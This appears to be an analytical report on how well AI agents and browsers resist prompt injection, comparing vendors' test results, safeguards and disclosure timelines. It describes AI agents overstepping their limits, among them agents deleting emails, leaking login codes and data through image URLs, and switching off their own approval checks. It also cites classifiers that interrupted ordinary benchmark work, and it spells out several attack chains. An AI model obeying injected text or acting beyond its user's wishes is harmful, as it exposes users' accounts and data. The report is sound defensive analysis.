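| Browser (129 scenarios, 10 attempts each) | 31.5% | 0.5% | 62.8% | 3.9% |
| Coding (40 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | 7.03% | 2.09% | 57.5% | 37.5% |
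| Screen control (14 scenarios, 200 attempts each) | 7.14% | 5.11% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

The safeguards cut the attack success rate per attempt about 60-fold in the browser, but only about threefold in coding and by little more than a quarter in screen control. The rise in the last row is noise, because it comes from one scenario in which a single attempt out of 200 succeeded. Still, the safeguards made no measurable difference to an attacker with 200 attempts at an agent that controls a screen.

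Differences in how the attacks were prepared may explain part of this. The red-teamers had refined their browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried the same attacks on the other models. For screen control, Shade optimised its attacks directly on the test cases. The safeguards therefore did best against attacks that had not been tuned to the system being tested. Nasr and colleagues found that near-zero attack success rates like these often rise sharply once attackers adapt to the defence. Browser use and screen control also differ in other ways, so these results cannot show how well the browser safeguards would withstand an attacker who had practised on them.

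### Separating the model from the product

An earlier experiment separates the two more cleanly. In November 2025, Anthropic published browser results for four models in three set-ups, with an attacker that adapted and had 100 attempts per environment:

| Model | Model alone | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
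| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate more than the better model did, whichever is applied first. Starting from Sonnet 4.5 without safeguards, switching to Opus 4.5 divides the rate by 1.7, and then adding the safeguards divides it by a further 5.7. In the reverse order, the safeguards divide the rate by 7.3 and the switch to Opus 4.5 divides it by a further 1.4.

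Anthropic's old safeguards had done very little. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* attributes the improvement to better classifiers and ways of intervening, which Anthropic developed after the first preview of its browser extension. Evidently, a safeguard can provide almost no protection until the vendor works to improve it.

The May 2026 browser test covered newer models, again with reasoning on:

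| Model | Attempts, model alone | Attempts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.4% |

The unprotected rate drops with each generation in this table, as VentureBeat says, but I would not call that a general trend on this evidence. The attackers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, which put it at a disadvantage compared with its successor.

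Opus 4.8 was the weaker of the pair on the other two surfaces, with 7.03% versus 2.34% in coding and 7.14% versus 0.46% in screen control. Mythos Preview, the most resistant model in the table, is also older than Opus 4.8.

The ranking changes again when safeguards are added. Mythos Preview was about five times as resistant as Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but about five times as vulnerable with them. This is probably because Anthropic's safeguards rely on probes, which are small detectors trained on a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe that works well on one model may work badly on another, so a product's resistance can't be calculated by simply multiplying the separate effects of the model and the safeguards.

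By July, Anthropic could add a second layer, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before they are carried out. Its auto mode combines this classifier with the probes, which inspect incoming content. In the browser test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, attacks succeeded 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5 when neither had safeguards. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against either, so the difference between the two models disappeared in the product, at least for these attacks. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, and it sets no limit on the success rate of new kinds of attack.

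### The same model without the product

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's claim of near-immunity applies only to the company's own software. That matters because many companies build agents on a model they reach through its API, the interface that lets outside software send text to the model and receive its output. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.8 comes without the safeguards when a developer uses it this way. This is compatible with Anthropic's description of the probes as a default in most of its agentic products.

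A start-up that builds a browser assistant on the API would therefore start with a rate much closer to 31.5% than to 0.5%. The exact rate would depend on its own prompts, tools and permissions. The start-up could add a separate classifier or ask for confirmation, but it could not build probes like Anthropic's, because an API returns the model's output and not its internal representations. Anthropic states that Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, always runs with probes, even when auto mode is off, so Cowork users are not exposed to the unprotected rate.

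Two products that run the same model can therefore differ greatly in how well they protect against prompt injection, and a buyer who knows only the model's name cannot tell which one protects better.

### Training and model size

The best evidence that training matters comes from experiments on a single model. In one by Guo and colleagues, training alone cut the success of human attackers by about two-thirds. Comparisons between successive models don't isolate the effect of training as well, but some show large improvements. Between Opus 4.8 in May and Opus 5 in July, the rate of successful attacks without added protections fell more than eightfold in the browser and more than twelvefold in coding, though Anthropic does not say which change produced the gain.

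Resistance can also get worse from one model to the next. The browser rate rose from 5.9% for Mythos Preview to 29.7% for its successor, Mythos 5, in what appears to be the same set of environments. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4-thinking resisted 99.8% of known attacks on connectors (links to outside apps), while GPT-5.5 resisted 96.3%. These reversals suggest that resistance doesn't come automatically with general progress and needs separate work for each new model.

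Part of that work is finding attacks to train against. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes existing red-teaming methods as a bottleneck that does not scale. To address this, OpenAI trained an attacking model through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. A small developer may not be able to afford that, while the largest companies have to decide how much computing power to divert from other uses.

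Model size explains less of the difference. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their models, so comparisons usually rely on product tiers instead. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 models did much worse than the flagship on Anthropic's test, but slightly better on OpenAI's own. In the November browser test, Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model, had a slightly lower unprotected rate than Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 5 later did far better in the browser than the more capable Mythos 5. A smaller model may be somewhat easier to fool, other things being equal, but tiers also differ in training, and no published comparison varies only the size.

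### Surface and permissions

A browser agent reads pages that anyone can write, often while logged in to the user's accounts. A coding agent in a closed repository is less exposed to hostile text. Where an agent works should therefore matter a great deal, and early results suggested it did. VentureBeat reports that attackers often broke Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, but that it resisted every attack in a coding environment across 200 attempts.

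Much of that contrast probably came from differences between the attackers. For the coding tests of Opus 4.8, Anthropic had Gray Swan train a stronger version of Shade, because the standard one could no longer break its latest models. The stronger version succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 12.71% of coding attempts. In screen control, where Anthropic kept the attacker it had used for Opus 4.7, the rate was 12.0%. Opus 4.8 also had nearly equal rates on the two surfaces, but the attackers differed, so this does not show that the surfaces are equally hard to defend. The high browser rates come from attacks by human professionals, so they reflect those people's skill as well as the dangers of the web. Sonnet 5 even did better in the browser than in screen control. Some surfaces are probably harder to defend than others, but nobody has published a test that uses equally strong attackers on each.

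Products can also prevent harm by restricting an agent's permissions. An attack test normally gives the agent whatever access the attack needs, because otherwise there would be nothing to measure. The success rate therefore doesn't reflect the protection a product gains by withholding that access, even though this may prevent the harm completely. The Rule of Two, a guideline against combining untrusted input, private data and outside action, works by withholding access.

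A practitioner at the security company Sophos, writing in SC Media, says users want agents that can read their data, understand outside content and take action. He calls the danger created by this combination "the architectural cost of usefulness", and says companies' trials of agents have failed because the agents were too constrained to be useful. He gives no figures, and his employer sells security products, but his point fits the designs described earlier, which all gain security by narrowing what the agent can do.

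### Open weights

When a developer releases a model's weights, it gives up control over how the model is deployed. It cannot force anyone to run a filter, and it cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. Attackers can also practise attacks on their own machines without anyone noticing.

The latest figures for some of these models are very poor. Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, late in 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers in these tests compromised Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro.

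A developer's loss of control over deployment cannot explain all of this gap, because Gray Swan ran the tests itself rather than relying on customers who might have been careless. The model was easy to hijack as Nvidia released it, which points to the training that Nvidia controlled. Some of the gap may also come from filters that closed vendors run on their own servers, which would improve a closed model's results if Gray Swan tested it through the vendor's API.

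An open-weight developer can still supply protection separately. Meta offers LlamaFirewall, which combines a classifier for incoming text with a second model that audits the agent's behaviour. VentureBeat reports that it cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often because the benchmark is public, and the protection exists only where the deployer installs it. But a company that runs an open-weight model can read the model's internal representations and could train its own probes, which a customer of a closed API cannot do.

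### What protection costs

A separate classifier has to process everything the agent reads, and the agent has to wait for the result before it acts. Probes need less computation because they reuse numbers that the model computes anyway. Anthropic says it tries to minimise delay but gives no figure for it.

False alarms are probably the larger drawback. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless page in 200 and an agent reads 50 pages during a task, at least one false alarm would interrupt about 22% of tasks (1 − (1 − 0.005)^50). Real injections are rare by comparison. If one page in 100,000 contains one, the classifier raises about 500 false alarms for every real attack it scans. A vendor can reduce false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive, but the classifier will then miss more attacks.

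Anthropic made a trade of this kind with Opus 4.8. In coding, with safeguards on, 2.09% of attack attempts against it succeeded, compared with 0.43% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic acknowledges the regression but considers the new model "a better trade-off between robustness and false positives". It does not publish the false positive rate, so outsiders can see the loss in security but not the benefit to users. Two months later, the attack success rate for Opus 5 with probes was 0.18%, which suggests that the loss soon became avoidable.

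Misuse classifiers, which watch for forbidden requests from the user rather than for injections, give an idea of how much a safeguard can interfere with legitimate work. The blogger Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's classifiers used to trigger on 42% of FrontierBench, a capability benchmark, but triggered on only 5% with Opus 5. OpenAI's classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered on it. Anthropic's measurements of resistance to attack changed little as the share fell, so most of the earlier interruptions apparently did not improve security.

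Each confirmation request uses up some of the user's attention, and requests protect less as that attention runs out. If a user reads only one request in five with care, confirmation can stop at most about a fifth of the attacks that reach it. Anthropic reports no test in which a person had to approve the agent's steps, so its success rates do not measure how much protection confirmation adds in practice.

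Strict designs reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete. Debenedetti and colleagues found that their system, CaMeL, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantee in force, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% an undefended system completed. CaMeL has to write its plan before it reads any outside content, so it is probably less able to handle a request such as "do what the email asks" than a request to send a reminder.

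### Why the strict designs remain unused

No mainstream agent framework has adopted CaMeL or the two-model design that preceded it, according to SC Media, even though a loss of seven percentage points seems tolerable for a guarantee that no classifier can offer. SC Media also reports that no version of CaMeL is ready for production use, and it names Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI among the products that use neither design. Microsoft has developed a related design, FIDES, which PYMNTS lists alongside the company's more conventional filters.

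The reasons are partly inferred. AgentDojo's tasks are well defined, but customers give agents vague ones, where the loss could be much larger. Writing the security policies is manageable for a test bed but laborious for a product that connects to thousands of apps. Users notice a failed task at once, but they never see the attacks that a strict design prevents. SC Media adds that no widely understood catastrophe has yet forced company boards to take up the issue. A vendor whose classifiers already stop every attack in its own tests also has little incentive to sell a less capable agent, even though those classifiers could still miss attacks in real use.

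### Constraints and choices

Some of these causes are real constraints. No vendor can make a current language model separate instructions from data with certainty, and none can offer an agent that reads strangers' messages, sees private files and acts freely without accepting some risk. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot take them back, although it chose to release them.

Other differences come from vendors' choices, including some by Anthropic, which has the best-documented protection. Claude Code includes a sandbox enforced by the operating system, but SC Media notes that the user has to switch it on. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, also has a sandbox that is off by default. Both sandboxes already exist, so leaving them off spares users some friction but saves the vendors no engineering work. Auto mode is also optional. Whether to offer safeguards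 to API customers is as much a commercial decision as a technical one.

Training falls somewhere between the two. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the Arena, and about a year later Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest injection rate on Gray Swan's tracker. The tests differ, and filters around the newer model may have helped, but the change is large enough to make it unlikely that Google faced a fixed technical limit. This does not show that Google had neglected the problem before, since the methods that worked in 2026 may not have been available when it trained the older model. Without figures for what each vendor spent on protection and when, outsiders cannot distinguish a company that tried and failed from one that had other priorities.

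## Did haste to release leave some products less protected?

Haste may have left Perplexity's Comet browser less protected than it could have been, but the evidence is circumstantial. Across products, there is no clear link between early release and weak protection. AI browsers are the best test because four companies released similar ones within four months. An AI browser has a built-in assistant that reads the pages the user opens and, in most versions, can also click and type on them.

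| Product | First release in 2025 | Who got it first | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | 9 July | Subscribers paying $200 a month and some people from a waitlist | Everyone, free of charge, on 2 October |
| Claude for Chrome | Late August | 1,000 subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan | All Max subscribers on 24 November, other paid plans on 18 December |
| Gemini in Chrome | September | Desktop users in the US, without the ability to act on pages | Agent functions for paying US subscribers in January 2026 |
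| ChatGPT Atlas | 21 October | All Mac users, with agent mode for paying users only | Other systems later |

No published test ran the same attacks on all four products at launch, so any comparison depends on what the vendors disclosed and what outsiders happened to look for.

### Comet and the audit before its launch

Perplexity, an AI search company, gave its Comet browser to selected Windows users in June 2025, according to Engadget's *Perplexity's Comet AI browser is available now for $200 per month*. Perplexity meant the July release to challenge Google's dominance in search and browsing, PPC Land reports. To work with Gmail or Google's calendar, the browser's assistant needed access to the user's complete Google profile, according to heise online's *Perplexity's own browser "Comet" with integrated AI agents now available*. Perplexity also advertised "enterprise-grade security", a phrase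 that Tom's Hardware called a red flag.

Sixteen days after the launch, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported a serious flaw in Comet. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a demonstration in which an attacker hides instructions in a Reddit comment. A user opens the page and clicks a button to summarize it. With no further action from the user, the assistant looks up the user's email address, requests a login code for the user's Perplexity account, reads the code in Gmail and posts both the address and the code in a reply to the comment. The attacker can then take over the account.

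The rules that stop one website from reading another's data in an ordinary browser don't help here, because the assistant moves between sites with the user's own privileges. Chaikin and Sahib traced the flaw to how Comet passed part of the web page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July. Perplexity changed the browser two days later, but Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. On 13 August, 19 days after the report, the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published the details a week later. PPC Land reports that Perplexity's head of communications told the press, "This vulnerability is fixed." Brave later added a note to its post saying that further tests had shown Perplexity still had not fully blocked this kind of attack.

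Perplexity had known about such attacks since at least April, when it hired the security company Trail of Bits to test Comet before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes several working attacks, all of which sent the user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server when the user asked the assistant to summarise a hostile page. The assistant accepted text disguised as a security check, a system message or a user request. One fake warning worked only because the testers had accidentally misspelt some words. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent. The assistant evidently had some resistance, but a small change in wording could determine whether an attack succeeded.

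Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says the company closed these gaps before launch. Yet Brave's attack in July also began with a summary and ended in Gmail. Trail of Bits attributes the problems it found to the system not treating external content as untrusted, and Brave gave nearly the same diagnosis three months later. Perplexity may have blocked the specific attacks from the audit without fixing the underlying weakness, just as a model trained to resist a fixed list of attacks can still fail against new ones. Or a later change to the browser may have reopened the gap.

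On 1 October, Brave reported to Perplexity that Comet would also follow instructions hidden in screenshots, in text too faint for a person to notice. Perplexity made the browser free for everyone the next day. Its announcement, which PPC Land quotes, called Comet "the most sought-after AI product of the year". Brave published the screenshot flaw on 21 October in Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, which gives no date for any fix. A company can hardly cancel a worldwide release because of a report it received the day before, so the timing alone does not show recklessness. But Perplexity had already been warned by the July flaw and its trouble fixing it.

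The security company ActiveFence published another flaw in Comet four days after the general release. Hidden prompts could make Comet show phishing links, and Perplexity raised the flaw's severity rating only after the first disclosure, according to ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025). Researchers at LayerX found that a web address could carry instructions that made the assistant fetch data from connected email and calendars, according to Schneier's *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (2025). Another security company, SquareX, reported that a component of Comet could give attackers control of users' devices. Perplexity called that report "entirely false", according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*. The dispute concerned conventional browser security more than prompt injection.

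Perplexity later added BrowseSafe, which scans pages for injections and detects 91% of them, according to The Decoder. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of getting past the scanner, an attacker with ten attempts would get at least one through about 61% of the time. The model might still ignore an injection that got through, so users could be harmed less often than that.

### Atlas and OpenAI's admission

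OpenAI released Atlas worldwide in a single day, but only on Macs, and it offered agent mode only as a preview for paying customers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) lists several restrictions on the agent. It could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other programs on the computer. On sensitive sites, such as banking sites, it would pause unless the user was watching. Users could also run it in a logged-out mode, without access to their accounts.

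In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that these safeguards "will not stop every attack" and told users to weigh the trade-offs when deciding what to share with the agent. The next day, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem". Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, welcomed his candour but complained that OpenAI had said too little about the defences in the launch announcement. He also tried the feature that is supposed to pause the agent when the user looks away. It did not trigger on GitHub or on a banking site, and Atlas kept working after he switched to another program. OpenAI had presented the feature as protection for this kind of site, though one person's trial on one day can't show how often it failed.

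Outsiders soon found flaws. Fortune (2025) reports that one user showed a web page could tamper with the clipboard while the agent was clicking on the page, and Tech Digest reports that others hid instructions in shared documents. OpenAI answered Fortune's questions by pointing to Stuckey's general account of its defences, so there is no repair time to compare with Perplexity's 19 days.

Two months after the launch, OpenAI described a larger update in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It had trained a model to attack the browser agent. This attacker proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would react, including its private reasoning, and the attacker revises the injection and tries again. In one case, it planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office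 reply. The attacker also found strategies that neither OpenAI's human red-teaming nor outside reports had uncovered. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. According to Tech Digest, the company declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks.

The update shows that OpenAI could find serious weaknesses without help from the public. OpenAI has not said when its automated attacker became good enough to find them, so it is unclear whether it could have done so before October. If the tool was ready by then, waiting two months would have spared users this exposure. Otherwise, a delay would have helped only if OpenAI had held the product back until someone built the tool.

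### Claude for Chrome and the limits of a pilot

Anthropic first tested its Chrome extension with 1,000 people. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* said the company still had to fix some vulnerabilities before a general release. It asked for testers whose work was not safety-critical and advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites. Users had to give the extension permission for each site and confirm risky actions such as purchases. Anthropic also blocked whole categories of websites, including financial services.

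The only published attack success rate for any of the four products at launch comes from Anthropic's own tests. Across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new protections and 11.2% with them. Both figures come from an autonomous mode in which the agent seldom asks for confirmation, so they may overstate the risk in normal use. Before Anthropic added the protections, one test message posing as a request from the employer's security team got Claude to delete the user's emails.

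An agent that fails one time in nine is not well protected, and in the November tests described earlier, these launch safeguards made little difference against a more persistent attacker. Anthropic's caution therefore consisted of exposing few people to the weakness. Suppose every user meets one attack a year. If a product has 1,000 users and attacks succeed 10% of the time, attackers would succeed about 100 times. A product ten times as resistant, with a success rate of 1%, would still suffer about 10,000 successful attacks if it had a million users.

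Comet also began with a restricted group. Perplexity took 85 days to go from its first subscribers to a free general release, and Anthropic took about 90 days to open its extension to all Max subscribers. The releases differed mainly in how far each company widened access and the reasons it gave. Perplexity went from paying subscribers to anyone with a computer, and emphasised demand in its announcement. Anthropic moved to a larger group of paying customers, and says that improvements in its safeguards since the launch informed the decision.

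Google added Gemini to Chrome in stages. The assistant arrived in September 2025, according to AfroTech, citing CNBC. It could then answer questions about a page but could not click or type, so an injection could mislead the user but could not make purchases or send email. Google published its plan for protecting the agent functions in December and released those functions to paying US subscribers the following month. The plan included a second model that checks each proposed action against the user's request. This model is not given the web page, so text on the page cannot influence it directly. Google makes the most widely used browser and had the most users to lose, which may explain its patience just as well as any special concern about injection does.

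### Copilot, coding agents and the time it takes to fix a flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's email and documents, is a useful contrast because it was no longer new when its best-known flaw came to light. Microsoft had sold it to businesses since November 2023. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about an attack it later named EchoLeak. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot an unrelated question, Copilot retrieves the email as background material. The instructions make Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image, and the program sends that data out when it tries to load the image. The employee does not have to open the email or click on anything.

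Microsoft had protected Copilot with a classifier for injections and restrictions on outside links and images, but Aim Security found a way past each. Microsoft took about five months to close the flaw, roughly eight times as long as Perplexity needed for its first apparent fix. It said that no customers had been affected. Copilot had been on the market for more than a year, and Microsoft was among the most experienced vendors in the industry. Haste before launch is a poor explanation for a flaw that survived that long, although Microsoft kept selling Copilot while working on the fix.

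Vendors of coding agents differ widely in how quickly they fix reported flaws. In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a series of flaws in AI products, most of them coding agents, and described how each vendor had responded. Anthropic fixed a data leak in Claude Code in about two weeks. Microsoft took about six weeks to fix a flaw in GitHub Copilot that allowed an injection to change the agent's own settings and switch off user approval. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, left flaws open for more than 120 days after he reported them.

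These times measure diligence only roughly, because some repairs are much easier than others. A vendor may need only an afternoon to stop an agent from running a particular command without approval, while restricting which websites the agent may contact can break tasks that customers rely on. A fix can also be too narrow, as Perplexity's was. Willison reports that careful vendors responded to Rehberger's work by stopping agents from editing their own settings, but that Rehberger then showed in September how two agents on the same computer could edit each other's settings.

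The order of release does not predict the response times either. Claude Code was the newest of these three products and had the fastest fix. GitHub Copilot had been on sale since 2022, though its agent mode was also new in 2025. Three products are too few to establish a pattern, but slow fixes after a report seem to result more from priorities than from launching early.

### Does earlier or wider release go with weaker protection?

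Perplexity's Comet, the earliest of the four browsers, had the fewest documented protections, while OpenAI's, the last to arrive, had a long list of them. That fits the idea that haste weakens protection, but the companies also differed in resources and experience. Perplexity is far smaller than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which had more people and computing power for training models to resist injections. OpenAI had also been running web agents for longer than Perplexity by October. According to AfroTech, it introduced Operator, an agent that uses websites, in January 2025, six months before Comet.

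In this group, the more widely released products were not less protected. Atlas reached the most people on its first day, yet its agent appears to have had firmer limits than Comet's. Fellou, a small browser, was weaker than either in one respect. Brave's researchers found that asking Fellou to visit a hostile page could be enough to make it follow instructions there, even without a request for a summary. They reported this on 20 August 2025 and published it two months later, again without a date for a fix. Willison could not tell from Brave's account whether Fellou or Perplexity had fixed the flaws it described.

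A rival explanation is that late entrants learn from the mistakes of early ones. Shivan Kaul Sahib, who leads privacy and security at Brave, claims in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. Two months before Atlas appeared, Brave had publicly urged vendors to separate agent browsing from ordinary browsing and to ask for confirmation before sensitive actions. Atlas has a distinct agent mode and does ask for confirmation. However, OpenAI had worked on the same problem for its earlier agents, so some of these protections probably predate Brave's advice. If late entrants learn this way, the first company's users are exposed to mistakes that help its competitors protect their own users. Early products would then tend to be weaker even if nobody rushed, because their developers had less to learn from.

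In September 2025, after Brave's first disclosure and Rehberger's series had publicized the problem, the software company Notion released an agent that could search the web and read a team's private files. Willison reports that by the next day, a researcher had shown that hidden text in a PDF could make the agent send out a client list. The attack worked because the search tool accepted whole web addresses, including ones the agent had just built out of private data. That same month, Anthropic released a web-fetching tool that refused addresses the model had made up itself. Notion's agent was running an Anthropic model in the demonstration. A protection against this kind of data theft was therefore known and in use when Notion launched, so its omission is easier to explain by hurry or oversight than by the lack of a known defense, though the dates don't establish which of the two it was.

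Another defence of early release is that real use exposes flaws that tests miss. Anthropic made this argument for its pilot, saying that internal tests cannot reproduce the full variety of what people do in their browsers. Its safeguards improved greatly over the next three months, which partly supports the argument, but Anthropic also credits model training and its own red team. OpenAI found its new class of attacks with an automated attacker inside the company. Even if real use is indispensable, Anthropic got it from 1,000 volunteers, so the argument justifies a limited release but gives little support for a general one.

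The number of published flaws is also a poor measure of weakness, because researchers look hardest at products that are popular or easy to obtain. At least half a dozen security companies examined Comet. Few outsiders could test Claude for Chrome while it was limited to 1,000 selected users, and a researcher looking for attention had more to gain from a browser with millions of people on its waitlist. Brave also had commercial reasons to examine Comet, since it was building a similar agent for its own browser and stood to gain if customers doubted a competitor. But those reasons don't discredit its finding, because Perplexity accepted that the July flaw was real, and Trail of Bits, which Perplexity was paying, had found much the same weakness.

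### What the vendors knew

Proof of deliberate haste would be an internal record showing that a vendor knew of a weakness, had a way to fix it, and released the product anyway to meet a deadline. No such record is public for any of these products. The Trail of Bits audit comes closest because it shows what Perplexity knew in April. It also counts in Perplexity's favour, since a company indifferent to security would not have paid for the test. If Perplexity had published the findings before launch, users could have judged the risk themselves, but the account appeared only in February 2026, ten months after the audit.

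OpenAI announced its trade-off. It released Atlas knowing that some attacks would succeed, and left users to decide which accounts to let it access. Its reasoning may have been sound at the time. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection on any significant scale, and if attacks are rare, even a fairly vulnerable agent does little harm. But attackers have more reason to learn the technique once millions of people use such agents, and OpenAI itself expected them to invest heavily in it.

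Evidence that competitors influenced the timing is weaker still. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Makes AI-Powered Browser Available to All at No Cost* presents the free release as a way to compete with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025) describes the Android version, released a month after Brave's second disclosure, in similar terms. Both are journalists' readings of the market, and neither cites a decision to skip a safeguard. Anthropic wrote in its own announcement that browser agents from other developers were already emerging and that this made its safety work more urgent. The same pressure could have been a reason to release sooner, and Anthropic did launch with a known attack success rate of 11.2%, but it kept the number of users small until the rate had come down.

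## Do permissive features go with weaker protection?

Vendors can also compete by restricting their products less. Many users prefer a chatbot that refuses fewer requests or an agent that interrupts them less often, and some companies advertise this. Critics suspect that these companies also invest less in protection, because filters and approval prompts add refusals and interruptions. If that is right, the products with the fewest restrictions should do worst under attack.

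Whether a permissive feature weakens protection against prompt injection depends on which restriction the vendor has removed. Some vendors let an agent run commands without approval, which removes a check that might have stopped an injection. Others relax limits on what a model will say or draw, for example by allowing erotica, which doesn't give the model any more access to a user's mailbox.

### Sexual content at xAI, Meta and OpenAI

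Elon Musk's company xAI has promoted its chatbot Grok as less restricted since launching it in November 2023, when the company said Grok would answer "spicy" questions that other systems reject. In July 2025, xAI gave paying subscribers animated companions, including a flirtatious anime character called Ani, and it soon added a Spicy mode for sexual images and video. Grok launched a year after ChatGPT, and offering what its competitors refused was one way to stand out.

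Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes of children, to make them look undressed or nearly so. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. X first limited the image tool to paying users and then, in mid-January, blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then, regulators in several countries had started to act. xAI continued to allow some sexual content, and in March TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* described Grok as famous for its Spicy mode and looser guardrails. Users generally didn't need a jailbreak to get the edited photographs. The scandal therefore showed that xAI had failed to impose a restriction, but it is little evidence of how well Grok resists an attacker.

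In August 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Reuters also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Mark Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. His complaint suggests a commercial motive, though the account is second-hand. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages about children a mistake and removed them after Reuters asked about them. In January 2026, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

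OpenAI never released its version. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults. He told critics that OpenAI was not the world's moral police (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*, 2025), and publicly defended the feature in terms of adults' freedom rather than revenue. The feature missed its original December date, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* reports that OpenAI then postponed it again to do more urgent work.

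In late March 2026, OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relies on the Financial Times, attributes the decision to objections from investors and people inside the company. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. TechSpot adds that the company was focusing on other products. All of these may have contributed to the decision.

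None of the three cases involved prompt injection. At most, they are signs of how each company weighs caution against appeal.

### Coding agents that run without approval

Coding agents offer a more direct test, because vendors sell the removal of approval prompts as a feature. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% in a later count. Some users avoid the prompts by turning off all permission checks, with a command whose name includes "dangerously". A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

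Auto mode replaces the human approver with a classifier. The agent may read files, and edit those inside the user's project, without review. The classifier examines riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. The agent's explanations therefore cannot influence its decision, and text injected into a web page cannot reach it directly. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier sees the proposed command but not the file, and finds no request from the user that would justify the command.

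The classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no filter wrongly blocks 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower check with reasoning then clears most of these, so 0.4% remain blocked. The slower check also lets more dangerous actions through. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

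Few people seem to do that. Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers used a coding agent, and each session included one permission request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Testers also became less careful as they went on, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

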